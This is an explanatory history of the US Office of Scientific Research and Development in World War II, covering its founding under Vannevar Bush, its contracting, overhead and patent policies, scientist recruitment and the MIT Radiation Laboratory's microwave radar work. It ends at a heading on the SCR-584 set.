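# The Office of Scientific Research and Development in World War II and its long-run effects

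## What was the Office of Scientific Research and Development?

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the United States government agency that directed civilian research during the Second World War. It existed from June 1941 to 1947 under a single director, the engineer Vannevar Bush. OSRD paid universities and companies to research military problems ranging from submarine detection to malaria. Economists call research that a government pays outsiders to do extramural research. OSRD's programmes included work on radar, mass-produced penicillin and the proximity fuze (which sets off a shell when it comes near its target), as well as early work on the atomic bomb.

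Almost everything OSRD paid for was applied research or development. Applied research looks for a way to solve a practical problem. In development, engineers then refine a device that works in the laboratory until a factory can make it and a soldier can use it. Basic research is done to learn how something works, with no particular use in view. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 2023) quotes Bush's praise for people who pursued "subjects of their own choice".

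Work on uranium illustrates the difference between basic and applied research. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were doing basic research when they split the uranium atom shortly before the war. Their result made possible the applied research that OSRD's contractors did three years later, when they compared five ways of producing the material for a bomb. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's senior administrators, held that the time for basic research is before a crisis. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat 2021) compares OSRD's wartime focus on applied research with Bush's advice, in his 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, to spend public money on basic research in peacetime. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, since OSRD relied on a stock of existing knowledge that had to be replenished.

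### Research before 1940

Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture (Gross and Sampat 2023, *America, Jump-Started*). Industry and philanthropic foundations, chiefly Rockefeller and Carnegie, funded most academic work. Many academics were content with this because they feared that public money would restrict their freedom. Earlier attempts at large-scale federal support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted to know where their money went. The government did have some laboratories of its own, such as the National Institute of Health, which had existed since 1930 but had a small budget and spent most of it in-house.

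Military research was in poor shape too. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, the Army General Staff cut its research and development allocation by half in 1936 because it believed that its weapons were adequate and that the money was better spent on repairs and production. A few years later, Bush found that the military knew little about what science could offer in a war, and that scientists knew nothing about what the military needed.

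### From a one-page plan to an agency

Bush was well placed to do something about it. He had been vice-president and dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before he moved to Washington in 1939 to head the Carnegie Institution, a private research organization. He had also helped found the company Raytheon and built a machine that solved differential equations (Kline and Dexter 2016, *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*). He worked out his plan with Conant, with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, and with Frank Jewett, president of both Bell Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences.

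Jewett thought the Academy was unsuitable for the work, even though its purpose was to advise the government. It could respond when a department asked for help, like "a doctor waiting for clients", but it could not choose military problems to work on by itself. The government's chief auditor had also ruled that the Academy must find its own working funds whenever it administered research for a federal agency, and it had far less than a national programme would need.

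Bush's model was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which he had chaired since October 1939. Congress had created NACA in 1915. NACA had civilian leadership, access to congressional funds, and the power to place research contracts with universities and firms. Bush wanted a similar body for every field of military importance other than aeronautics. An early draft would also have let the new committee build and run laboratories, but the drafters later removed that power.

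On 12 June 1940, with France close to collapse, Bush presented the plan to President Franklin Roosevelt on a single page. Roosevelt approved it after about ten minutes. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush had already won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, and cleared the plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies. On 27 June a formal order created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman. The order used the authority of the Council of National Defense, a body from the First World War, so the committee could start without a new act of Congress.

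Some people in Washington called this an end run, a grab for money and authority by a small group of scientists. Bush later agreed, in a passage that appears in the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*, but claimed that no other route would have been fast enough. He was an interested party, and much of OSRD's history comes from the people who ran it. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) advise caution with such accounts because some of the writers had policy aims.

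The NDRC had eight members: Bush, Compton, Conant, Jewett, the physicist Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology, the commissioner of patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. It could choose which problems to work on without waiting for a request from the services, and it could sign research contracts with individuals, universities and companies. Its money came from funds at the president's disposal. At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the committee chose to contract out all of its research, a radical step for a federal body at the time. Within a year it had placed more than 200 contracts in radar, optics, chemical engineering, atomic fission and other fields.

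The committee's limits also became clear in that first year. It could show that a new device was practicable, but the Army or Navy then decided whether to develop and manufacture it. It was not responsible for medical research, a serious gap because disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war. It also ranked equally with NACA and the military laboratories, so nobody had the authority to coordinate the three research programmes.

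*Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) addressed each of these defects. Issued on 28 June 1941, it created OSRD inside the Executive Office of the President, with a director who reported to the president personally. It made the new agency responsible for developing devices as well as researching them, and for advising the War and Navy Departments on how their own research fitted into the overall effort. OSRD could also receive regular appropriations from Congress, which the NDRC could not. Bush became director. He had insisted on reporting directly to the president because, as he explained years later, "you couldn't get anything done in that damn town" without the president's protection (Department of Energy, *Office of Scientific Research and Development*).

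The NDRC continued as the weapons and devices branch of OSRD, with Conant as its new chair. It recommended contracts, and Bush made the final decisions. Roosevelt also set up a second branch, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), led by the pharmacologist A. N. Richards of the University of Pennsylvania. Bush was reluctant to take on medicine because several groups were already competing for control of it, and he agreed only when Roosevelt promised to back him in any fight with other agencies. CMR had about one-tenth of the NDRC's budget.

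### How large was it?

OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41, when only the NDRC existed, to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the end of 1945–46 the agency had spent about $536 million on research and development, which Gross and Sampat convert to over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. If spending kept close to budget in the early years, roughly two-thirds of the money was spent after the middle of 1943. At its peak the agency had only 850 full-time paid employees and about 1,500 people in all, who oversaw the work of tens of thousands of scientists in other institutions. Contractors in ten states received 90 percent of the money.

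Estimates differ on how much OSRD increased federal research spending. Gross and Sampat put its total at one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) above what the whole government had previously invested. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of an earlier draft of their research, says OSRD's outlays "more than doubled" previous spending. Both cannot be true of the same baseline. Part of the gap may come from comparing a five-year total with a single earlier year. The smaller claim is safer, and it still describes a very large increase in a short time.

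The number of contracts also varies, even between papers by the economists Gross and Sampat. Their 2022 paper gives over 2,500, while their 2023 article counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. The second count is preferable because it comes from a contract-by-contract transcription of OSRD's archived records, and the statistical work on OSRD's long-run effects uses the same data. The breakdown in the 2022 paper also supports the lower count, since its 1,500 contracts from the NDRC, 570 from CMR and roughly 100 on atomic fission add up to about 2,170.

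### OSRD and the Manhattan Project

OSRD was separate from the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that built the atomic bomb, though people often confuse the two or know only the Manhattan Project. The bomb programme began before the NDRC existed, with an advisory committee on uranium that Roosevelt appointed in October 1939. In June 1940 he told that committee to report to Bush. It became a section of the NDRC, and from December 1941 Bush supervised it himself. As work moved from research to building factories, the Army took over in stages, and by 1 May 1943 OSRD's role had nearly ended.

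The Department of Energy lists appropriations for the Manhattan Project of $0.5 million under the NDRC, $14.6 million under OSRD and $2.2 billion under the Army. OSRD therefore paid for less than one percent of the project. The Army received about four times as much for the atomic bomb as OSRD spent on all its work.

Commentators who call for a wartime effort on a modern problem usually ask for a new Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat think OSRD is in some cases a better comparison, because it managed work on dozens of problems at once, most of them unrelated to fission. They also warn against copying either model entirely, since the United States had hardly any of its current research institutions in 1940.

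### What patents can and cannot measure

Much of the evidence on what OSRD achieved comes from patents. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, granted in return for a published description of it. Economists find patents useful because each one is a dated public record of the inventor, the place and the field of technology. Gross and Sampat prefer them to contract spending as a measure of OSRD's activity because they are an output of research and can be matched to other records. Patents are also a better guide to where people did the work, since OSRD's spending records show the main contractor, which may have had staff or subcontractors elsewhere.

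Federal money paid for the work that led to almost one in eight American patents at the wartime peak. That was more than five times both the prewar and the modern share, and nearly twice the share at the peak of the Cold War. The figure covers the whole federal government, so OSRD accounts for only part of it. The share can also rise because private inventors file fewer patents, not only because publicly funded research produces more.

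Patents are an incomplete measure of OSRD's output. Its contractors reported 7,910 inventions, of which 2,637, or one in three, were patented. (Gross and Sampat add patents from the Manhattan Project and a few other sources to reach the 3,137 in their analysis.) A raw count gives a small circuit improvement the same weight as a device that changed the course of a battle. OSRD's work also produced some 2,500 scientific articles and more than 10,000 technical reports, which a patent count leaves out.

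Patent counts understate the results of OSRD's medical work more than those of its other projects, because medical researchers in the 1940s had strong norms against patenting, particularly for publicly funded research. The Committee on Medical Research (CMR) placed roughly a quarter of OSRD's contracts, and patent counts capture little of what those contracts produced.

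## How did it move thousands of researchers onto war problems?

Because OSRD contracted out its research, it depended on people who already had jobs in universities and companies. Trained people were harder to get than money, and Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, calls manpower the limiting factor in the long run. Money was seldom the obstacle. When Bush suggested in June 1940 that the new committee might spend $5 million in its first year, some thought the figure very high. By 8 July he was asking for $10 million, and Congress was generous once it took over the funding.

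Much of what historians know about OSRD's procedures comes from Bush's memoirs, the book by the agency's official historian, James Phinney Baxter, and the administrative history that its executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, published in 1948. Bush also wrote the forewords to Baxter's book. The historian Larry Owens also used the agency's contract files, which he valued because they were further from the opinions of wartime leaders. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) accepts that Bush mobilized quickly but argues that his methods had lasting disadvantages.

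### Finding the people

In June 1940, before the NDRC formally existed, its future members began finding out what research the Army and Navy wanted and who could do it. By 20 June an Army general had sent three lists of research projects, and the Navy supplied similar information. Compton listed the projects under way in government laboratories, especially those that the services were likely to cut back as they turned to production.

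Jewett wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their facilities and scientific staff. Conant then wrote to fifty institutions with extensive facilities for advanced research. He asked them to name only the fields in which they were "exceptionally qualified", and to describe any current project that might have a use in war. By early August Carroll Wilson, one of the first people Bush hired, had turned the replies into a report that the staff called "the Bible". OSRD's business office added to it as it learned of new facilities. After Pearl Harbor the agency also surveyed industrial plants, mainly to find companies that could turn a working laboratory device into something fit for mass production. It hoped the same company might then manufacture the device.

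The NDRC approached universities first because American industry was about to receive enormous weapons orders, and the committee did not want to take too many scientists from companies.

### Choosing the problems

Each civilian member of the NDRC except Bush took charge of a division. Tolman had armour and ordnance, for example, and Compton had detection and instruments. The divisions consisted of small groups of specialists called sections, each assigned to a particular military problem. By December 1942 the work had outgrown the original five divisions, and the committee reorganized into 18.

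A project usually began in a section. The idea could come from the section's own members, from the Army or Navy, or from an Allied government. The section turned it into a proposal with a plan of action, a list of possible contractors, and estimates of cost and time. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could also approve urgent requests immediately.

Bush wrote in his memoirs that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. In 1946 he attributed OSRD's success to "extreme decentralization". Owens instead emphasizes that Bush centralized the management of research in Washington and left contractors to perform it. Both accounts are partly right, because specialists thought of many of the projects but none went ahead without approval from the top.

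Bush's first condition for any project was that it should help win the current war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb had a better chance of being ready in time. He also kept the agency's scope narrow. The NDRC turned down research on steelmaking, synthetic rubber and substitutes for tung oil, and it left a separate council to sift ideas from private inventors. When nobody knew which technical approach would work, OSRD often funded several at once. Its leaders also ranked projects, since two good ones might need the same physicists. Radar, atomic fission and penicillin came near the top.

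The military services strongly influenced which problems reached the committee. Baxter reports that they were more likely to ask for help in a new field, such as microwave radar, than with rifles, artillery or hand grenades. The Army's Ordnance Department wanted little help from the NDRC with tanks. OSRD's choice of problems therefore depended on which military offices would accept civilian advice, as well as on where research could do the most good.

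CMR instead invited laboratories to submit their own proposals, which it passed to the Division of Medical Sciences of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The division had begun setting up committees a year earlier, around the medical problems the services expected to face, but had never had a budget. Over thirty committees, whose members included hundreds of leading medical researchers, judged the proposals in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers, and the division gave each proposal a letter grade. CMR usually followed the division's advice, and Bush gave final approval. When an important problem attracted no proposals, CMR's members approached the researchers they thought most suitable.

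Gross and Sampat cite a historian who calls CMR, the medical branch, the first sustained, large-scale use in medicine of peer review, the now-routine practice of having other specialists in the field judge research. CMR gave researchers more say over the subject than the NDRC did because they wrote the proposals, but they could expect money only if their subject mattered to the war.

### Placing the work

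Once a section had a problem, it looked for the contractor who could solve it fastest and best, with cost and fairness as secondary concerns. The NDRC preferred institutions that needed the fewest new staff, buildings and pieces of equipment. It also wanted some assurance of good work, from the strength of the proposal, the reputation of the researcher or institution, or both. Its leaders expected criticism for giving so much money to so few places and accepted that risk.

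The Chemistry Division was the quickest to start. On 29 August 1940, eight weeks after the NDRC's first meeting, the committee approved contracts with 19 institutions. Universities began work before the paperwork was finished, and research was well under way on campuses across the country by the start of the September term. One contract, to prepare certain arsenic compounds used in chemical warfare, went to the University of Nebraska, where a faculty member had done the most important recent American work on them.

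The NDRC could review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent telling the contractor to begin while the lawyers and accountants settled the terms. According to Stewart, contractors "almost invariably" started this way, weeks or months before they signed anything. The contracts were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. The agency could therefore drop a failing line of research without breaking a long commitment.

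Decisions were quick partly because few people had to make them. Baxter writes that Bush or Stewart could immediately settle a question that might have taken a large department two weeks, because the department would first have needed several offices to agree. He admits that any small agency would have this advantage.

The informality also put contractors at financial risk when money from Washington was late. In July 1941, when Congress was slow to pass its annual spending acts, MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to half a million dollars in salaries for key staff on the radar project. Compton then persuaded John D. Rockefeller Jr. to personally guarantee another half million. The federal money soon arrived, but a poorer university might not have been able to keep its team together.

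To keep its work secret, OSRD let nobody start until government investigators had checked them. Each person also had to take an oath and sign a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. After that, they received only the secret information their own job required.

### A contract that left the method open

Government research contracts had no strong precedent. Stewart took advice from Oscar Cox, a Treasury lawyer who had been helping other defence agencies, and Owens considers Cox's expertise essential to OSRD's success as a contracting agency. Under the main clause, the contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and send the committee a final report by a certain date. OSRD described the objective in general terms and left the method to the researcher.

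Leaving the method open let researchers suggest approaches that an official writing a detailed specification would have had to think of in advance. In October 1940 members of the Chemistry Division heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure oxygen in the breathing equipment used by aircrews. After several days of thought, Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), decided that oxygen's response to a magnet sets it apart from other common gases, and he designed an instrument around that property. The NDRC then paid Caltech to develop it.

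Bush explained in a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore that neither side to a research contract knows what the researcher will find, how they will find it or what it will cost. The government therefore cannot write specifications, invite competing bids, demand a bond against failure or restrict the method. The contractor meets its obligation by applying its skill to the problem and reporting the results, and the government pays whether or not the problem is solved.

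Bush called this approach "giving a man his head", but the freedom had limits. The historian Daniel Fox describes the OSRD contract as part contract and part grant. A grant supports a subject the researcher has chosen. Under an OSRD contract, the government and the contractor agreed on the objective, and the researcher then had wide discretion over how to reach it. Owens notes that officials of the Public Health Service had always preferred grants. A 1947 report to the president found that individual researchers usually did too, because grants let them follow a promising result wherever it led, with fewer inspectors and no fixed timetable. In wartime the limit was deliberate, because it kept researchers on problems that would help win the war.

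### Overhead

OSRD also had to make participation affordable. A university that lent its physicists to the government still had to cover overhead, or indirect costs, such as heating the laboratory, maintaining shared equipment and paying administrators. Under OSRD's "no-profit, no-loss" rule, contractors were supposed to recover the full cost of their work, including a share of overhead, and gain nothing more (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat 2025, *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*).

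In 1942 Bush set flat overhead rates for OSRD contracts. Universities received overhead equal to 50 percent of the salaries they paid on a contract, and firms received 100 percent because they had to pay tax. A university that spent $10,000 on salaries could thus claim another $5,000 in overhead, and a firm could claim another $10,000.

The flat rates were simple but imprecise. James Killian, a later president of MIT, called the correct rate a "metaphysical concept". OSRD's small audit staff could examine only the largest contractors. By the end of the war it had found that 51 percent of these had received too much, and they had to refund the difference. Stewart concluded that the policy had left institutions "neither richer nor poorer". The refunds support his conclusion for the audited contractors, but there is no such check on the rest. Azoulay and colleagues report evidence from the historian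 Carol Gruber that some universities may have tried to inflate their overhead.

### Patents

Patents caused more trouble with companies. The NDRC's first contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who should own the patent. The principle was that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign.

Stewart later described the problem from the companies' side. The NDRC was asking them to take their best people off their own projects and work at cost, using knowledge they had spent years and often large sums acquiring. The resulting invention might be only a small change to something the company already made, yet the government could bar the company from using it in its own business or even license it to a competitor.

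After long negotiations the NDRC offered different terms, which became known as the "long form" clause because of their length. The contractor had the first right to patent its inventions, and the government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to make and use them for military purposes. The NDRC had wanted the licence to cover every government use, but the firms would not agree. The contractor also had to report all its inventions. If it chose not to patent one, the government could do so, and the contractor then received a free licence to use it. The terms gave companies most of what they had wanted.

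The NDRC kept its original wording, the "short form", for projects in which the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. These included the big university programmes on radar, rockets and submarine detection. Medical contracts also used the short form, in keeping with norms against patenting in medicine. Contracts for atomic research began with the long form, but OSRD changed them when it became clear that the work might lead to a bomb. Because of a presidential directive, all later atomic contracts used the short form, according to *General Patents*, a volume of the official history of the Manhattan District. Officials were still renegotiating the older contracts when the volume was written.

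Neither clause ended the arguments. Owens thinks OSRD's most serious patent dispute may have been with Raytheon, the company Bush had helped to found. In the search for malaria drugs, many firms never signed formal contracts, and Gross and Sampat suggest that the short form may have put them off. CMR still needed to know what compounds the firms had, so it created categories of information that let them share data in confidence. The head of the malaria programme wanted to protect the firms' interests, while Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure. The final survey of antimalarial drugs covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions, so the compromise brought in a lot of information, even from companies that would not accept a contract.

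### The war and the draft

The overhead and patent terms removed objections to joining, and many people also had strong personal reasons to take part. The United States drafted more than 10 million men, and nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. Conant later observed that people "outdo themselves" when those close to them are facing battle. At OSRD's wartime peak, about 400 of its staff worked without government pay.

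Young men also had a more personal reason to join, because war research could bring a draft deferment. OSRD's Scientific Personnel office handled deferments for its own staff and its contractors' employees. A deferment lasted only as long as the work did. In June 1945 Lee DuBridge, who directed the radar laboratory at MIT, argued for keeping it open longer, partly because closing it would suddenly release 500 men under thirty, who would lose their deferments and end up in the Army. Patriotism and a deferment would both have pushed a young physicist towards war research, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

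Unlike the United States, Germany left most academic scientists to their peacetime research and drafted thousands of others, because its leaders expected a short war. Several thousand returned to laboratories in 1943, which Baxter considers too late to have had much effect. Japan also left most of its academic scientists out of war work, and its Army and Navy gave small sums to individual researchers instead of placing large contracts with universities. Baxter's comparison favors OSRD, whose official history he was writing, but he concedes that German war research was far more effective in the second half of the war.

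### How many scientists joined?

By October 1941 OSRD's research already involved 78 percent of America's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. Gross and Sampat take these figures from Stewart's history and add that "leading" was defined using *American Men of Science*, a biographical directory. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Starred Scientists* (1946) explains that the directory starred the names of scientists who had achieved distinction in their fields. Stewart probably counted the starred names, although Gross and Sampat do not mention the stars.

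The percentages describe an elite, and an ordinary chemist at a small college was probably much less likely to be involved. "Involved" could also mean anything from full-time research to occasional advice. The date matters more than the exact percentages, because October 1941 was two months before Pearl Harbor. Most leading physicists had therefore joined before the country was at war and before any of their relatives were in battle, so Conant's explanation cannot account for them. The survey, the quick contracts, personal approaches from well-known scientists and alarm at Germany's victories in Europe must have helped bring them in.

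### Central laboratories

At first Bush wanted researchers to stay at their home institutions. They could use their own laboratories, universities could keep their staff together, and teaching would suffer less. Most scientists and university presidents liked this arrangement, and Bush was still describing OSRD this way in December 1941.

Work on radar and rockets needed central laboratories from the start. These were new laboratories at host universities, where OSRD gathered researchers from across the country. Both programmes required airfields nearby, and the rocket researchers also needed firing ranges and large quantities of explosives. The Chemistry Division tried for many months to avoid central laboratories, but as the number of projects grew, it became harder to bring the chemists together or visit them often enough to keep them informed. Even an eminent organic chemist knows the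 techniques of only a small part of the field, and Baxter says that there were great gains when people with different skills worked in one place. The division eventually set up sizeable central groups at five universities, including Illinois and Northwestern.

A university that hosted a central laboratory might contribute little beyond its name and management. At Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which developed ways to jam enemy radar, the director came from Stanford, and more of the staff came from Californian institutions than from Harvard. In 1945 the staff of MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the centre of the radar programme, included people from 69 academic institutions. The universities that had released them had to search the country for replacement teachers, and so bore part of the burden of war research.

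Many of these researchers also had to change subject. Mathematicians and biologists worked on aiming guns and bombs, and psychologists devised ways to select and train the operators of new equipment. Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, said that his heart sank when Conant and a colleague asked him to work on explosives, a subject he did not know. Within a year he had found a new manufacturing process that, according to Baxter, saved the government more than $100 million. Bachmann is a favourable example, since an official history was more likely to include him than a chemist whose move led nowhere. Baxter says that the central laboratories gave people a chance to develop quickly, though often in a narrow subject and usually outside their chosen field.

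### Getting devices into use

A device had no military value until a factory could make it and soldiers knew how to use it. The Army, the Navy or both assigned at least one liaison officer to each project. These officers passed information between researchers and the services, and helped arrange field tests and move devices into mass production.

The system was often frustrating. A scientist who worked on aircraft guns might not know that one Navy bureau was responsible for the gun turrets and another for the sights. Once he had found the right officers, the Navy might send one to sea and another to Europe before his next visit. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush had to win support from other Navy offices to get around it. In the official history, Baxter says that relations with the services improved as the scientists proved their skill and discretion, and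 he quotes a Navy admiral's praise for how well the two sides had adapted. But Owens cites a later study by Montgomery Meigs, who found that antagonism between the Navy and civilian experts slowed the campaign against submarines.

Bush also wanted scientists to have a voice in strategy. From May 1942 he chaired a committee on new weapons that reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The committee met 59 times before the war ended, but even Baxter calls it only a partial solution, because its members never worked directly with the officers who planned operations.

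OSRD created an Engineering and Transition Office to help move devices from the laboratory to the factory. When a device was ready for testing, the office found a manufacturer to produce enough units for a field trial, which might need one radar set or thousands of rockets. The office had to check that the factory's version performed as well as the laboratory's, and that the manufacturer could get scarce materials and expand production if the trial succeeded.

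In trials, military testers who had no expert with them often misused a device or drew the wrong conclusions from its performance. So OSRD began sending scientists along with the equipment, and it set up an Office of Field Service to organize this. The office's staff later helped troops use finished devices in combat. They tried to stop soldiers from giving up on good equipment after an early fault, and from relying on it for jobs it could not do.

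The Office of Field Service matched civilian experts with the military units that needed them, and Owens likens it to a dating service. Reading the contract files gave him the impression that engineering often mattered more than science to OSRD's daily work. He thought the most valuable ability was moving comfortably among universities, industry, government and the military.

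## How did the radar programme work?

Radar was the NDRC's largest programme, in both money and staff. During the 1930s, researchers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany independently found ways to detect aircraft and ships by bouncing radio waves off them, and by 1940 the US Army and Navy had working sets. The NDRC concentrated on radar that used much shorter waves, which the military laboratories could not generate with enough power.

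### Pulses and beams

A radar set sends out a short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, and detects the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the delay before the echo gives the distance. An aircraft 15 km away returns an echo after about 100 microseconds, because the pulse travels 30 km out and back. The pulse lasts about a microsecond. The transmitter then stays silent for at least a thousand times as long, so that distant echoes can return before the next pulse. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar* (1945), a US government report, wartime sets could time an echo to about a thirtieth of a microsecond, and so measure distances to within 5 or 10 yards.

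Radar finds a target's direction with its antenna, which concentrates the waves into a beam like a searchlight's. The echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target. The width of the beam in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 10 cm wave therefore needs a dish 1 metre across for a beam a tenth of a radian wide, or about 6 degrees. A wave of 1.5 metres, about the shortest that radio engineers had mastered when the war began, needs an antenna 15 metres across for the same beam. An aircraft can carry the 1 metre dish but not the 15 metre antenna.

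Besides giving a more accurate bearing, a narrow beam puts more of the transmitter's energy on the target, so the set can detect things farther away. It can also separate two aircraft flying close together. It picks up fewer stray echoes from the ground and the sea, which might otherwise hide a low-flying aircraft, and it is harder for an enemy to jam.

The obstacle was a lack of power. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy reports that sources of waves much shorter than 1.5 metres gave no more than about one-hundredth of the power that airborne radar required. The outgoing pulse and the returning echo each spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. A set therefore needs sixteen times the power to double its range. With everything else equal, one-hundredth of the power would cut the range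 by more than two-thirds.

In the summer of 1940 the NDRC set up a Microwave Committee to study these short waves, or microwaves. Its chairman, Alfred Loomis, had a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York, where a small group of physicists and engineers experimented with microwaves that summer. They made little progress towards a practical radar set because they had no tube that could produce strong enough pulses.

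### The cavity magnetron

Physicists at the University of Birmingham in England, led by Mark Oliphant, had just built one. Their device, the cavity magnetron, is a vacuum tube with a heated rod at its centre and a thick block of copper around it. The rod gives off electrons, and a high voltage pulls them towards the copper. A magnet bends their paths, so they swirl around the rod instead of flying straight across.

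The copper block has a ring of cavities cut into it, each opening onto the central space through a slot. As electrons sweep past the slots, they set up electrical oscillations in the cavities, much as blowing across the mouth of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength, and a loop of wire in one of them carries the power out towards the antenna. The solid copper block could handle much more power than ordinary radio tubes, which needed tiny parts to work at short wavelengths.

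A British technical mission under Sir Henry Tizard came to Washington in September 1940 to exchange military secrets, and brought a magnetron with it. Two of its members, John Cockcroft and Edward Bowen, showed the device to members of the Microwave Committee at Tuxedo Park on 28 and 29 September. It produced pulses of 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 cm, according to the National Defense Research Committee's 1946 report on its radar work. Baxter describes it as the most valuable cargo ever to reach American shores. The American programme therefore owed much to research that OSRD had not paid for.

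The mission also urged the NDRC to specialize in microwaves and to set up a large laboratory, staffed from universities and industry, like those the British already had. The most urgent need was a radar set small enough for a night fighter, so that its crew could find enemy bombers in the dark. The British suggested a second project, a microwave radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns. On 18 October the committee adopted both projects, together with a navigation system that Loomis had proposed, and voted to recommend MIT as the site of the laboratory.

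### The Radiation Laboratory

The committee had also considered the Carnegie Institution, an airfield in Washington and space at Bell Laboratories. It concluded that academic scientists would be easier to gather at a university. MIT was close to the sea, which the British thought important, and could get space at Boston's airport. Nearly twenty of its staff had already been working on microwaves. The organizers called the new centre the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose.

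Work began on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists and, according to the National Academies, a starting budget of $455,000. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, helped recruit physicists, including the director, DuBridge, who came from the University of Rochester. Nuclear physicists were useful because cyclotrons, which accelerate particles, run on powerful high-frequency radio equipment. Bowen, who had worked on airborne radar for years, stayed on as the British liaison officer and taught the newcomers most of what they knew about the military problem. Some of the newcomers expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and then disband.

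Before the laboratory opened, the committee had given companies contracts for several versions of each main part of the night-fighter set: the magnetron, the unit that fed it bursts of power, the antenna, the receiver and the display. One of the hardest parts to develop was a junction that let the same antenna transmit a powerful pulse and then receive a faint echo.

The laboratory's first complete system, on the roof of an MIT building, detected the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941. Early attempts to detect aircraft failed. On 7 February the Microwave Committee, at a gloomy meeting in Washington, learned by telephone that the set had tracked a small plane to a distance of 4 km. A month later an airborne version detected other planes at up to 8 km. In June the laboratory sent a set to England for comparison with the British one. The American transmitter was more powerful and the British receiver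 more sensitive, and combining the two gave good results.

By the spring of 1941 Britain had beaten off the Luftwaffe's daylight attacks, but German submarines were sinking more ships. The night-fighter set performed so well in a flight over water on 27 March that the laboratory began adapting it to search for submarines, which spent much of their time on the surface. The laboratory also added a display that mapped the surroundings, with the radar at the centre and each echo as a spot of light. The Navy tested a shipboard version on the destroyer *Semmes* in May and ordered it from Raytheon by the end of June.

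No microwave set was in combat use at the end of 1941. Then submarines began attacking ships along the American coast, and the laboratory hurriedly converted night-fighter parts into search sets for ten B-18 bombers. On the night of 1 April 1942, one of these planes detected a submarine from about 18 km away and bombed it. The British received fourteen sets of a related design between August and December, in time for a campaign against submarines in the Bay of Biscay.

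Loomis's navigation system, Loran, was the laboratory's one project that did not use microwaves. Pairs of stations on shore sent out radio pulses at fixed times, and a ship or aircraft measured the time between the arrivals of the two pulses. If two pulses left together and arrived 100 microseconds apart, the ship was 30 km closer to one station than to the other. All the points where this is true lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A second pair of stations gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed. Loran worked up to 700 miles from the stations by day and 1,400 by night, with an error of about one percent of the distance. The ship sent out no signal that might give away its position. Four stations on the Atlantic coast began regular service in October 1942.

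### From research to production

The laboratory had about 450 staff at the start of 1942, 1,700 at the end of that year and 2,700 a year later, and it eventually grew to nearly 4,000. The work changed too, and DuBridge described 1943 as mainly a year of engineering and production. By June of that year the Army and Navy had received nearly 6,000 sets designed by the laboratory and had 22,000 on order. Many of the new employees were young or had no technical training, and the senior scientists spent more time on administration.

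The original plan was to build a rough working model, show it to the Army or Navy, and leave the rest to a manufacturer. This seldom worked, because few companies had any experience with radar, and those that did were overloaded with other war orders. Gross and Sampat quote Henry Guerlac, the laboratory's historian, who wrote that the laboratory had to introduce new manufacturers to the problem, give them detailed specifications and test equipment, and help design special tools. It also arranged small trial orders before the large ones. Some manufacturers had to work out new ways to pack and ship the sets.

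The laboratory therefore brought the manufacturers into the design work. A company sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device and prepare drawings. The two sides then built and tested prototypes before the company set up a production line. The Army or Navy joined them in frequent meetings about parts, subcontractors and schedules. Working this way, Philco, a radio company in Philadelphia, took one of the laboratory's radar sets to full-scale production in nine months. By the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often worked on a project from beginning to end, and the laboratory's researchers followed it into the factory.

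OSRD also had a model shop, the Research Construction Company, that could build small numbers of sets for urgent needs before a factory was ready. It made 50 harbour-defence sets in 1942. American forces took five of them to North Africa, where the sets detected aircraft that flew too low for the older long-wave radar.

### One set from need to service: the SCR-584

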